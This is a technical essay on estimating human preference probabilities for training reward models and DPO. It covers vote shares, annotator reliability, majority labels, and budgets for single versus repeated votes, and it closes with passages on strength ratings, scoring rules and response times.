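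A further experiment suggests that the real uncertainty is larger than the stated margins. When Cho and colleagues retrained Pythia with other values of c, the AlpacaFarm win rate was 49.1 per cent at 0.3, 57.1 at 1, 53.1 at 10, 48.3 at 30 and 50.5 at 100. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 changes the target for a 14 to 9 vote only from 0.600 to 0.606, and the target for a 3 to 1 vote from 0.67 to 0.72. It's hard to see why such small changes would lower the win rate by 8 points, so much of the difference may be due to chance in training. The 57.1 in the table is also the highest of these five results, which were all measured on the same test prompts. None of the runs used the plain vote share, so we can't tell from them whether the imaginary votes helped at all.

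### What a Reddit score measures

The formula assumes that each vote is an independent choice between the two answers. Reddit's votes don't fit this description, because readers vote on each comment separately and may upvote both or neither. Cho and colleagues used each comment's score as its number of votes, but the score is the comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

Suppose that 100 readers upvote both A and B, 20 more upvote only A, and nobody downvotes. The scores are 121 and 101, which give an estimate of about 0.545, even though everyone who voted differently on the two answers favoured A. Subtracting downvotes also loses information, because a comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes gets the same score as one with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

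A comment's score also depends on how many people read it. In an example from Cho and colleagues, someone asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. The top comment scored 6,018 and the next one 21. The formula turns these scores into a probability of 0.996, and the usual standard error would be less than 0.001. Part of the gap must come from merit, since the top comment explains the difference clearly. But Reddit generally shows popular comments near the top, where more people read and upvote them, so the score probably exaggerates how many readers would choose the top comment in a direct comparison.

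Readers can also see how others have voted, and may follow them. If any two votes on a pair have a correlation ρ, the variance of the vote share is p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With a correlation of 0.1, the 110 votes in the 101 to 9 example would estimate p about as precisely as nine independent votes, and no number of votes would be more precise than ten independent ones. The formula could therefore greatly overstate the certainty of large scores, although the actual correlation on Reddit may be higher or lower.

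Cho and colleagues obtained similar gains without any votes. For the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, they used 2 to the power of the score in place of a vote count. A one-point difference therefore gives a ratio of two to one, and a target of about 0.67 at most scores, whether or not two-thirds of people would agree. With these targets, Pythia's win rate on prompts from the dataset rose from 50.1 to 57.4 per cent, with margins of error of 1.9. This suggests that training can benefit from a rough ranking of pairs by how clear the choice is, even if the probabilities are arbitrary.

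### Inferring which annotators are reliable

A vote share gives every annotator equal weight, even if some barely read the responses. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers, as long as the annotators label overlapping sets of items. Their method assumes that every item has one correct label and that annotators make mistakes independently.

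The procedure starts with the majority label on each pair as a provisional answer. It estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers, then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to more accurate annotators. It repeats the two steps, using the new probabilities to update the accuracy estimates, until the estimates converge. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM).

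Suppose the procedure has converged to accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for three annotators. The most accurate one chooses A and the other two choose B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, so A is correct with probability 0.8, even though its vote share is only 0.33.

Estimating annotators' accuracies from their agreement rates requires at least three annotators who label the same pairs. With only two, the agreement rate can't show which of them makes more mistakes. A third annotator provides two more agreement rates, which are enough to estimate all three accuracies if the annotators make mistakes independently, do better than chance, and are each equally accurate whichever answer is right. If some annotators share a bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, their mistakes aren't independent and the procedure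 will overestimate their accuracy.

For a matter of taste, a soft target should be the share of people who prefer the response. Dawid and Skene's method instead estimates how confident we should be that a label is correct, which can be very different. If 70 per cent of annotators always like short answers and 30 per cent always like long ones, the method will treat the minority as consistently wrong. As votes are added, its probability for the short answer will approach 1 on every pair, although the population share is 0.7.

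The same difficulty applies to related methods for language models, including *RE-PO*, which estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, set it out particularly clearly. They consider chatbot users who occasionally see two responses to their own question and pick one. Since no two users judge the same pair, there is no overlap to exploit. Cai and Li instead take one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, on the theory that attentive users will choose the stronger model more often. They assume

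P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the average probability that people prefer the stronger model's response, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention.

If μ is 0.6 and users pay full attention, they pick the stronger model 60 per cent of the time. They also pick it 60 per cent of the time if μ is 1, meaning everyone prefers the stronger model, but attentiveness is only 0.2. We therefore can't distinguish real disagreement from careless clicking using the clicks alone, however many there are. Cai and Li instead assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of examples labelled by engineers or language experts.

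With only 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is 0.07, nearly as large as the 0.1 by which μ exceeds one half. A user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style will also look inattentive, so a filter based on η would remove some of the disagreement that a soft target should record.

### How many votes public datasets hold

Few public datasets contain several human votes on each pair, and those that do rarely contain more than five.

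| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Pairs with split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3–5, average 3.5 | 24% |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | about 39% |
| HelpSteer3 | about 20,000 after processing | several | "a substantial fraction" |
| Reddit TL;DR, pairs with repeated labels | 3,217 | at least 2, average 7.6 | shown only in a chart |

The shares of split votes come from Zhang and colleagues, who counted pairs on which annotators preferred different responses. They left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, so the share with any disagreement is higher. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2's. The average numbers of votes and the figures for TL;DR (a dataset of Reddit post summaries) come from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).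 It lists 21,000 pairs for HelpSteer2, but this may count individual responses, since the dataset has about 11,000 prompts with two responses each.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the votes in HelpSteer3 and also uses PersonalLLM, a much larger dataset with ten votes on each pair. PersonalLLM's votes come from reward models rather than people, so its vote shares are not estimates of a human preference probability.

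We can't compare the shares of split votes directly, because asking more people makes a split more likely. If each annotator had a 0.84 probability of choosing the favourite in every pair, the votes would be split on 27 per cent of pairs with two annotators, 50 per cent with four and 83 per cent with ten. The difference between HelpSteer2 and MultiPref is too large for the number of votes alone to explain. It may come from the method, because HelpSteer2 had annotators rate each response separately for helpfulness and derived a preference from the difference between the ratings.

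MultiPref has four votes per pair, two from crowd workers and two from experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagree on 50.1 per cent of pairs, although some of these disagreements are between a preference and a tie. Both groups are internally unanimous on 2,885 pairs, and they name opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of those. Jha interprets this as a difference between the two kinds of annotator, but with only two votes per group, chance alone could produce it. If every annotator in both groups had a 0.8 probability of choosing the more popular response in every pair, with no ties, the groups would name opposite winners on 11 per cent of the pairs where both were unanimous.

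The way researchers process the votes can also introduce errors. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, then discard pairs with an even split. If people are evenly divided on a pair (p = 0.5) and it receives four votes, none of them a tie, it survives this filter only when one response gets three or four of the votes. The soft target for that response is then at least 0.75 and averages 0.8, even though the true probability is 0.5.

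Some researchers train on fewer votes than they have. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen vote from each MultiPref pair, to imitate ordinary preference data, and kept the majority of the annotators' votes for testing.

A few votes on each pair can still be used to test predictions over a whole dataset. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that the expected squared difference between a prediction and a vote share is the squared error against the true probability plus the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of votes. With four votes and p = 0.7, a perfect prediction would have an average squared error of about 0.05 rather than zero. The sampling variance is the same for every prediction, so on enough pairs the more accurate of two models will still have the lower average error.

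## Many votes on each pair or one vote on many pairs

Ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs cost about as much as one vote on each of 10,000 pairs. The ten votes give each pair a soft target. But a single vote from a randomly chosen annotator is a noisy but unbiased target, so on average, training on single votes has the same effect as training on the true preference probabilities. A developer might therefore skip explicit soft targets and spend the whole budget on new pairs.

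### Why a random vote can replace a soft target

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator votes on a pair. Let Y be 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B, and let q be the model's current probability of A. Y has mean p, and the cross-entropy loss is linear in its target, so

E[−Y log q − (1 − Y) log(1 − q)] = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

E[q − Y] = q − p.

The top line is the expected loss, and the bottom line is the expected slope of the loss with respect to the reward margin. Both are the same as for a soft target of exactly p. The slope with respect to any model parameter is the slope with respect to the margin times a factor that doesn't depend on the vote, so the expected gradient is also the same. The result also applies to DPO, which uses the same loss.

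Single votes make training noisier because each one adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the loss gradient with respect to the margin. If p is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.5, a soft target always pushes the margin up by 0.2 (times the learning rate). A single vote pushes it up by 0.5 with probability 0.7 and down by 0.5 with probability 0.3. The average push is still 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Over 1,000 similar pairs, the standard deviation of the average push is only about 0.015.

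*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same equivalence for any number of answer categories. In this version, the added noise in the gradient with respect to the model's outputs equals the probability that two annotators disagree. The noise is therefore largest on closely matched pairs and zero on unanimous ones.

The proof assumes the vote is a fresh draw, which is true only the first time a model trains on it. On later passes, the model has already moved towards the recorded vote and may be memorising it. A model can memorise a vote share of 0.67 from three annotators as easily as a single vote of 1, but the share is usually closer to p.

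### What majority voting changes

The equivalence no longer holds if the developer collects several votes and keeps only the winner. The expected target is then the probability that a majority favours A, which is further from one half than p is. With p = 0.7 and three votes, this probability is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The table shows the reward margin that minimises the expected loss.

| Votes behind each label | Majority for A if p = 0.7 | Margin if p = 0.7 | Margin if p = 0.9 |
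|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 | 3.55 |
| 11 | 92% | 2.47 | 8.13 |

More votes make the majority label more likely to match the response most people prefer, but they also make the learned probability less accurate. In DPO with β = 0.5 and p = 0.7, training on majority labels from eleven votes raises the odds of A against B by a factor of 139 relative to the reference model, when the correct factor is 5.4.

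Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out the effect on a whole trained model. In their basic setting, m annotators label each of n examples, and the probability of a label is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the example's features. A reward model with fixed features and a trainable final layer fits this description if each example is the difference between two responses' features. They compare logistic regression on all nm votes with logistic regression on the n majority labels.

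When the model is fitted to all the votes, its weights approach the true weights as n grows. Fitting to majority labels instead gives weights that are in the right proportions but too large, by a factor that grows roughly as √m, so the model tends to favour the right response but with too much confidence.

A developer who knows that every label is the majority of three independent votes can undo the exaggeration by converting a prediction of 0.784 back to 0.7. But the developer must also know the function that links scores to votes. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of vote count and function can produce identical majority labels, so the developer can't tell which combination is right from a dataset that contains only the winners. Even when the developer knows both, the scale of the weights becomes harder to estimate as the number of votes per label grows.

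Extra votes also help less when they are reduced to majority labels. In the simplest case that Cheng and colleagues analyse, with m votes per example, the variance of the weights' relative proportions falls in proportion to 1/m with all the votes, but only to about 1/√m with majority labels. Sixteen times as many votes per example would cut the variance to a sixteenth using all the votes, but only to about a quarter using majority labels.

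These comparisons assume that the logistic function is correct. If it isn't, extra votes on the same examples eventually stop improving the model trained on all the votes, while the model trained on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. Majority labels may therefore suit a developer who doubts the Bradley–Terry model, has many votes on each pair and only needs to know which response most people prefer, but they remain a poor basis for estimating how many people prefer it.

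### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average probability that people prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. Let τ² be the variance of p between pairs, and let v be the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single vote within a pair. With n pairs and m votes on each, the variance of the estimated average is

(τ² + v/m)/n.

New pairs reduce both terms, whereas repeated votes reduce only the one containing v. If creating a new pair costs as much as c votes, a budget of B votes pays for n = B/(c + m) pairs. The variance becomes

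(cτ² + v + mτ² + cv/m)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on m. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of votes per pair:

m = √(cv/τ²).

If the two models are about equally good, so that the average p is one half, the agreement rate determines the ratio of v to τ². τ² is half the amount by which the agreement rate exceeds 0.5, and v is half the disagreement rate. An agreement rate of 73 per cent gives τ² = 0.115 and v = 0.135, so the best m is about 1.08√c. The table shows the variance for the same budget, relative to the variance with one vote on each pair.

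| Votes per pair | New pairs free (c = 0) | A new pair costs one vote (c = 1) | A new pair costs ten votes (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 5.14 | 2.83 | 0.93 |

One vote on each pair is best if the prompts come from existing chat logs and language models write the responses, because a new pair then costs very little compared with a person's time to read it. If doctors have to write the prompts, a new pair might cost as much as 10 votes (c = 10), and three or four votes on each pair would be best. At 73 per cent agreement, a second vote on each pair is worthwhile only if a new pair costs more than about 1.7 votes.

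The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of pairs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar optimum for repeated calls to a model judge on a benchmark with a fixed number of items. Once the sample includes every item, choosing items adds no variance and only repeats can improve the estimate. The same would be true of human votes on a fixed set of pairs.

### When the formula applies to training

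A reward model has to learn both the average of p and how p depends on the content of the responses. In the setting Cheng and colleagues study, the variance of the proportions of the fitted weights has the same form as the variance of the average, (τ² + v/m)/n, up to a constant. However, τ² here measures how far the assumed link between scores and votes is from the true one, rather than how much p varies between pairs.

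If the assumed link is correct, this τ² is zero and the precision depends only on the total number of votes. Ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs are then as useful as one vote on each of 10,000. If new pairs cost anything, repeated votes are a better use of the budget, as long as there are still many more pairs than features to learn about. If the link is wrong, new pairs can reduce the τ² term but repeated votes cannot, and the budget formula applies with the new meaning of τ².

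New pairs probably help a language model more than this theory implies, because the model has far more to learn than the weights of a few fixed features. A thousand pairs may include no medical question or poem, and collecting more votes on those pairs can't add one.

Experiments have produced mixed results. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, cite a 2008 study by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis in which some decision-tree methods learned better from many labels on each example when the labels were very noisy. They also cite Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), who found the opposite for fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of noise. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable compared with labelling new ones as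 the noise increased.

Each handwritten digit in the MNIST experiment has a correct label, so repeated labels help remove mistakes. The result is therefore most relevant to preference pairs with a factual answer, rather than pairs on which people sincerely disagree.

### A test on image labels

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human votes on what each one shows. They trained an image classifier from scratch on 8,000 photographs for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured the cross-entropy between its predictions and the full human vote shares on the remaining 2,000 (lower is better).

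One version of the classifier was trained on the vote shares as soft targets. A second used hard labels, redrawn for each photograph from its vote shares at the start of every epoch. A third used each photograph's recorded votes in turn, one per epoch. All three therefore had essentially the same target on average.

With all the votes available, soft targets scored 0.510 and redrawn hard labels 0.505 over ten training runs. The standard deviations were about 0.025, so the difference is well within chance. Majority labels scored 0.728, and their calibration error was nearly four times as large. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount and is the basis of conservative DPO, scored 0.626. The classifier therefore did better when its training labels reflected which photographs people disagreed about, whether as probabilities or as redrawn hard labels.

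The researchers also simulated datasets with fewer votes by sampling from the full ones. The table shows the average scores over five runs.

| Training labels | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share as soft target | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Hard label redrawn every epoch | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Recorded votes in turn | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

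The hard labels did slightly better in every column. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but five runs were too few to reach significance even if they had all agreed. Soft targets also scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance variation may be about as large as the differences between methods.

The average target is the same, so any real advantage must come from how training proceeds. The models trained on hard labels had a loss that was less sensitive to small changes in their parameters, which researchers often associate with better generalisation. The noise in the labels may have kept the classifier from fitting the inaccurate vote shares too closely, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh do not show that this is the cause.

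Keeping the same hard label for longer worsened the score, from 0.503 with a new label every epoch to 0.546 with a new label every 5 epochs, 0.605 every 10 and 0.669 every 50. At 50 epochs per label, training used only four labels for each photograph. Soft targets based on five votes scored 0.59, so with a similar number of votes, combining them into a soft target worked much better than training on each one for 50 epochs.

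A typical preference dataset has one vote on each pair, and that vote never changes. No run in the experiment reproduced this, because even the slowest schedule changed the label three times. But developers usually train reward models for only a few epochs, which leaves much less time to memorise individual votes than 200 epochs do. The experiment also kept the number of photographs the same, so it didn't test whether one vote on 8,000 examples is better than eight votes on 1,000.

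The results support the narrower conclusion that a developer with several votes on the same example can train on a different vote in each epoch and expect about the same result as with a soft target, as long as the labels change often. The experiment used one image dataset and one small network, so it is unknown whether this also holds for preferences between long texts.

### The case for training on vote shares

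Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue for collecting several votes on each item and using the vote shares as targets. They call the distribution of votes "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it" when annotators have good reasons to disagree. They trained small classifiers on fixed features from larger models, using either vote shares or majority labels. The datasets were ChaosNLI, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another; POPQUORN, in which they rate how polite a text is; and CIFAR-10H-Hard, a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs with many ambiguous cases.

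| Dataset | Items | Average votes per item | Distance from vote shares: majority labels | Distance from vote shares: soft targets | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 3,700 | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 1,103 | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The distance is the KL divergence of the predictions from the vote shares on test items, averaged over ten runs. Soft targets reduced this distance on all three datasets, by much more than chance would explain. The paper gives the average reduction as 32 per cent, but the reductions calculated from its figures are 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20. Soft targets also made the classifiers' uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the two rose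 from 0.13 to 0.28.

Because the comparison is with majority labels, the results confirm that discarding minority votes is harmful but don't show that soft targets are better than single votes drawn at random. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, majority labels were much worse than soft targets, but redrawn hard labels were just as good as soft targets, and the same may be true here. Singh and colleagues also gave both methods the same items and votes, so they did not test the alternative of buying one vote on each of 100 items instead of 100 votes on one item.

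The claim that the vote distribution is the correct target holds for the population share but is too strong for the share in a small sample. With seven votes and a population share of 0.7, the standard error is 0.17, so the recorded share is noisy even if every annotator has a good reason for their choice. Singh and colleagues are more persuasive about datasets that a developer can't easily enlarge. If only 3,000 items are suitable and training must repeat them many times, several votes on each item help protect against memorising a single vote.

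Soft targets may improve predicted probabilities without improving the choice of the most likely answer, as they did on POPQUORN. Ohman and Koufakou (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, where three people labelled the emotions in sentences from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Hard labels could give the best scores for identifying which emotions were present, while soft targets gave predictions that better matched the annotators' disagreement. The hard labels included every emotion that any annotator chose, so the study does not test majority voting either.

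### What single votes cannot check

Collecting one vote per pair can also be the best way to decide which of two models is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt consider two classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as two reward models that each pick a preferred response. A developer has a fixed number of votes to find out which model more often picks the response most people prefer. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with enough votes, using one on each test pair gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate model. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception with fewer votes.

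Majority voting strengthens the signal less than extra pairs reduce the noise. If each vote matches the more popular response with probability 0.7, the expected difference in measured accuracy is 0.40 times the true difference. Three-vote majorities raise this to 0.57 times, an improvement by a factor of 1.42, and for three votes this factor can never exceed 1.5. Using the same votes on three times as many pairs reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

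Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including expensive new items, label errors that favour the worse classifier, and cases where the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. Their result also concerns only which response a model scores higher, so a reward model that predicts 0.99 for every pair with a true probability of 0.7 would count as perfectly accurate.

Single votes can test calibration, but a calibrated model can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose a model predicts a 0.7 probability that people prefer the first response in each of 1,000 pairs, and the true probability is 0.4 for half the pairs and 1 for the other half. With one vote on each pair, the first response will win about 700 votes. We would expect the same total if every estimate were right, but each one is off by 0.3.

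Two votes on each pair can detect the error. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be independent votes on the same pair, and let p̂ be an estimate made without either of them. Then

E[(Y₁ − p̂)(Y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)²,

because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Averaging this product over many test pairs therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared error, without the sampling noise that a single vote would add. In the example, the expected average is 0.09, whereas exact estimates would give zero. If the estimates were exact and every p were 0.7, the average over 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.007. The test could therefore detect typical errors of a little over 0.1.

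This measures the accuracy of the estimates as a group. The developer would usually need hundreds of votes on a single pair to check that its estimate is right to within a few hundredths. It may be sensible to divide the budget so that most training pairs get one vote and each pair in a separate test set gets at least two. Dorner and Hardt similarly recommend that benchmark developers first collect several labels per item on a small sample, to reveal ambiguous instructions and differences between annotators, and then collect single labels on a large scale.

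The two votes should come from different people, and the test set should involve many annotators. If the same few people judge every pair, their shared habits will affect the whole result. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters are needed to compare systems reliably. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, the best number of raters for comparing average errors was 40 when the simulation ignored each rater's habits across items, and 100 when it included them.

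## Asking each annotator for more than a choice

Getting a second vote on a pair requires another person to read both responses, but an annotator who has just read them can answer one more question in a few seconds. Developers and researchers have therefore tried to get more than a binary choice from each annotator, by asking an extra question or by timing the choice.

Each extra answer fits one of the four readings of preference probability, and using it to estimate the population share requires an assumption.

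| Extra answer | What it measures | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| "A is slightly better" | One person's strength of preference | Each level of strength corresponds to a known share of voters |
| "I'm 70% sure that A is better" | That person's credence | Confidence matches how often other people agree |
| "70% of people would choose A" | That person's credence about the population | Predictions are right on average |
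| Four seconds to choose A | One person's strength of preference | A particular model of how people decide |

### Strength ratings

Meta used strength ratings to train the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. It changed the loss to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) compares two sets of values for four levels of strength, one running from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. The extra term made the reward model more accurate on clearly different pairs, and the larger values helped more. But the larger values also made it less accurate on similar pairs.

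Subtracting m does not create a soft target. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators choose A, 30 per cent choose B, and all of them report a strength with m = 1. The loss is lowest at a reward margin of 1.43, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.81 rather than 0.70. Meta dropped the term for its next model because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

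*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) converts each annotator's rating to a number and uses it as the target in the cross-entropy loss. If the annotator rates A "better", the target is 1. "Same" becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" might become 0.75. The paper assumes that the average target over the population equals the share who prefer A. This can easily be false. If 40 per cent of people call A better and 60 per cent call B slightly better, the average target for A is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, although only 40 per cent prefer A.

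To make the assumption more plausible, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. But annotators would then be estimating other people's preferences instead of reporting the strength of their own. For example, an annotator who much prefers B but expects 75 per cent of people to choose A should answer that A is slightly better.

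If the assumption holds, graded labels are less noisy than votes. If the true probability is 0.8, a graded label that is 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6 has the right average and a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a single vote.

Liu, Pan and colleagues measured the benefit of graded labels with simulated annotators. They took probabilities from a large reward model and drew labels that matched those probabilities exactly on average. They then tested a small Llama model on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. The model scored 76.7 per cent when trained on yes-or-no labels, 81.0 per cent on five-level labels and 81.9 per cent on the exact probabilities. Accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset barely changed. The experiment did not test whether people can give accurate graded labels.

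### Tests with human ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked three to five annotators to compare the two responses in each HelpSteer2 pair directly. Annotators rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could not report a tie. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489.

The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings on each pair, and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or where the average rating rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but much of the increase follows automatically from discarding ratings that disagree. The filter removes a pair on which two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, even though a soft target should record that two-thirds vote share.

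On the remaining pairs, Wang and colleagues compared three losses using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The regular loss ignores preference strength, the margin loss is the one from Llama 2, and the scaled loss multiplies each pair's regular loss by its preference strength, from 1 to 3. The first two columns give reward-model scores on RewardBench. The last column gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, of language models trained with the corresponding versions of DPO.

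| Loss | Reward model trained from scratch | Reward model first trained on helpfulness ratings | DPO model on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 |

The scaled loss improved the reward model by 1.0 to 1.2 points. The choice of test tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point, so the gain is probably real but small. The differences between the DPO models were within the margin of error of 1.7 points.

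The scaled loss gives more weight to people with strong preferences, so the model no longer estimates the share of the population that prefers each response. If 40 per cent say that A is much better and 60 per cent say that B is slightly better across many similar pairs, the two groups' total weights are 1.2 and 0.6, and the model learns a probability of 0.67 for A rather than 0.4.

*ResponseRank* trains the reward model to give larger margins to an annotator's clear preferences than to the same annotator's slight ones, without assigning numbers to the ratings. On MultiPref, averaged over 30 training runs, this raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which is well within chance. Ranking pairs by how many of their four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points but required four votes on every pair.

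Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested directly whether the strength of a preference predicts other people's votes. On HelpSteer3, stronger ratings predicted a held-out annotator's choice when the other annotators agreed with one another. This fits the finding in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* that people repeat slight preferences less reliably. But the test does not establish that any level of strength corresponds to a particular probability.

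There may be no fixed conversion from strength of preference to probability. Khorasani and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model that divides the reward margin by a noise level for each prompt. A margin of 2 then gives a probability of 0.88 if the noise level is 1, but 0.73 if it is 2. People could therefore split differently on two prompts even if the typical strength of preference is the same. Their best method combines strength ratings, an estimated noise level and a correction for length. It beat ordinary DPO in 65 to 68 per cent of comparisons, but because it adds all three at once, the result doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

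### Paying people for honest probabilities

A developer can also ask annotators directly for a number, either how confident they are that A is better or what percentage of people they think would choose A. Annotators need a reason to answer either question honestly.

A proper scoring rule makes an honest answer the most profitable one. Suppose an annotator states the probability s that some event will happen, and let Y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared-error rule deducts (s − Y)² from the annotator's pay. For someone who believes that the probability is 0.7, the expected deduction is

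0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = (s − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is smallest when s = 0.7. Deducting the plain distance between s and Y looks just as reasonable, but rewards exaggeration.

| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cross-entropy loss is also a proper scoring rule, and developers can use such rules to train model judges as well as to pay people. But the rules give annotators little financial reason to think hard about small differences in probability. If the maximum deduction is a dollar, an annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses one cent on average.

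These rules score an annotator's confidence against a known outcome. On a medical question, the developer can look up the right dose and use that. But there is no correct answer to look up for whether the short answer about the sky is better than the long one, so the developer can't use these rules to check an annotator's confidence in their own preference.

The developer can score the first annotator's answer, s, against a second annotator's vote. If the developer draws the second annotator at random from the population, the vote is for A with probability p, and the first annotator's best answer is an honest estimate of p. The developer can also score s against the vote share of several other annotators, which reduces the role of luck without changing the best answer.

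This scheme pays annotators for predicting other people's votes, so the developer has to record each annotator's own choice separately. Paying annotators when their own choices match other people's would be a mistake, because those with minority tastes could earn more by hiding them, and the vote share would then overstate the size of the majority.

Predictions could be more precise than votes. If p is 0.7, one vote has a standard error of 0.46, so a prediction that is right on average and typically misses by 0.2 is as precise as about five votes. But if annotators overestimate A's share by 0.1 on average, collecting more predictions won't remove that error, whereas the standard error of the vote share falls to 0.1 with about 20 votes and continues to shrink as more are added.

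People also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If a population were split 70 to 30 and everyone overestimated their own side's share by 0.1, the average prediction of the majority's share would be 0.74 instead of 0.70. Neither HelpSteer2-Preference nor MultiPref asked annotators for predictions or numerical confidence, so these datasets can't be used to measure how large such errors are for language-model responses.

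### Response time

People generally choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model explains this as a build-up of evidence. While someone compares responses A and B, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards A at speed d, the value they place on A minus the value they place on B. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. They choose A when the total reaches +a, or B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a larger a, so they take longer but choose their favourite more consistently.

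Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the two standard results of this model:

P(A) = σ(2ad), average time = (a/d) tanh(ad),

where tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)). The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward margin of 2ad. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives d/a, so choices and times together reveal how strong the preference is.

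The last column of the table shows how much response times add. It compares the variance of estimates with and without them, using formulas that Sawarni and colleagues derive, for many choices on the same pair.

| Probability of A | Average time, relative to an even choice | Untimed choices that one timed choice is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
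| 0.99 | 0.43 | 10.8 |

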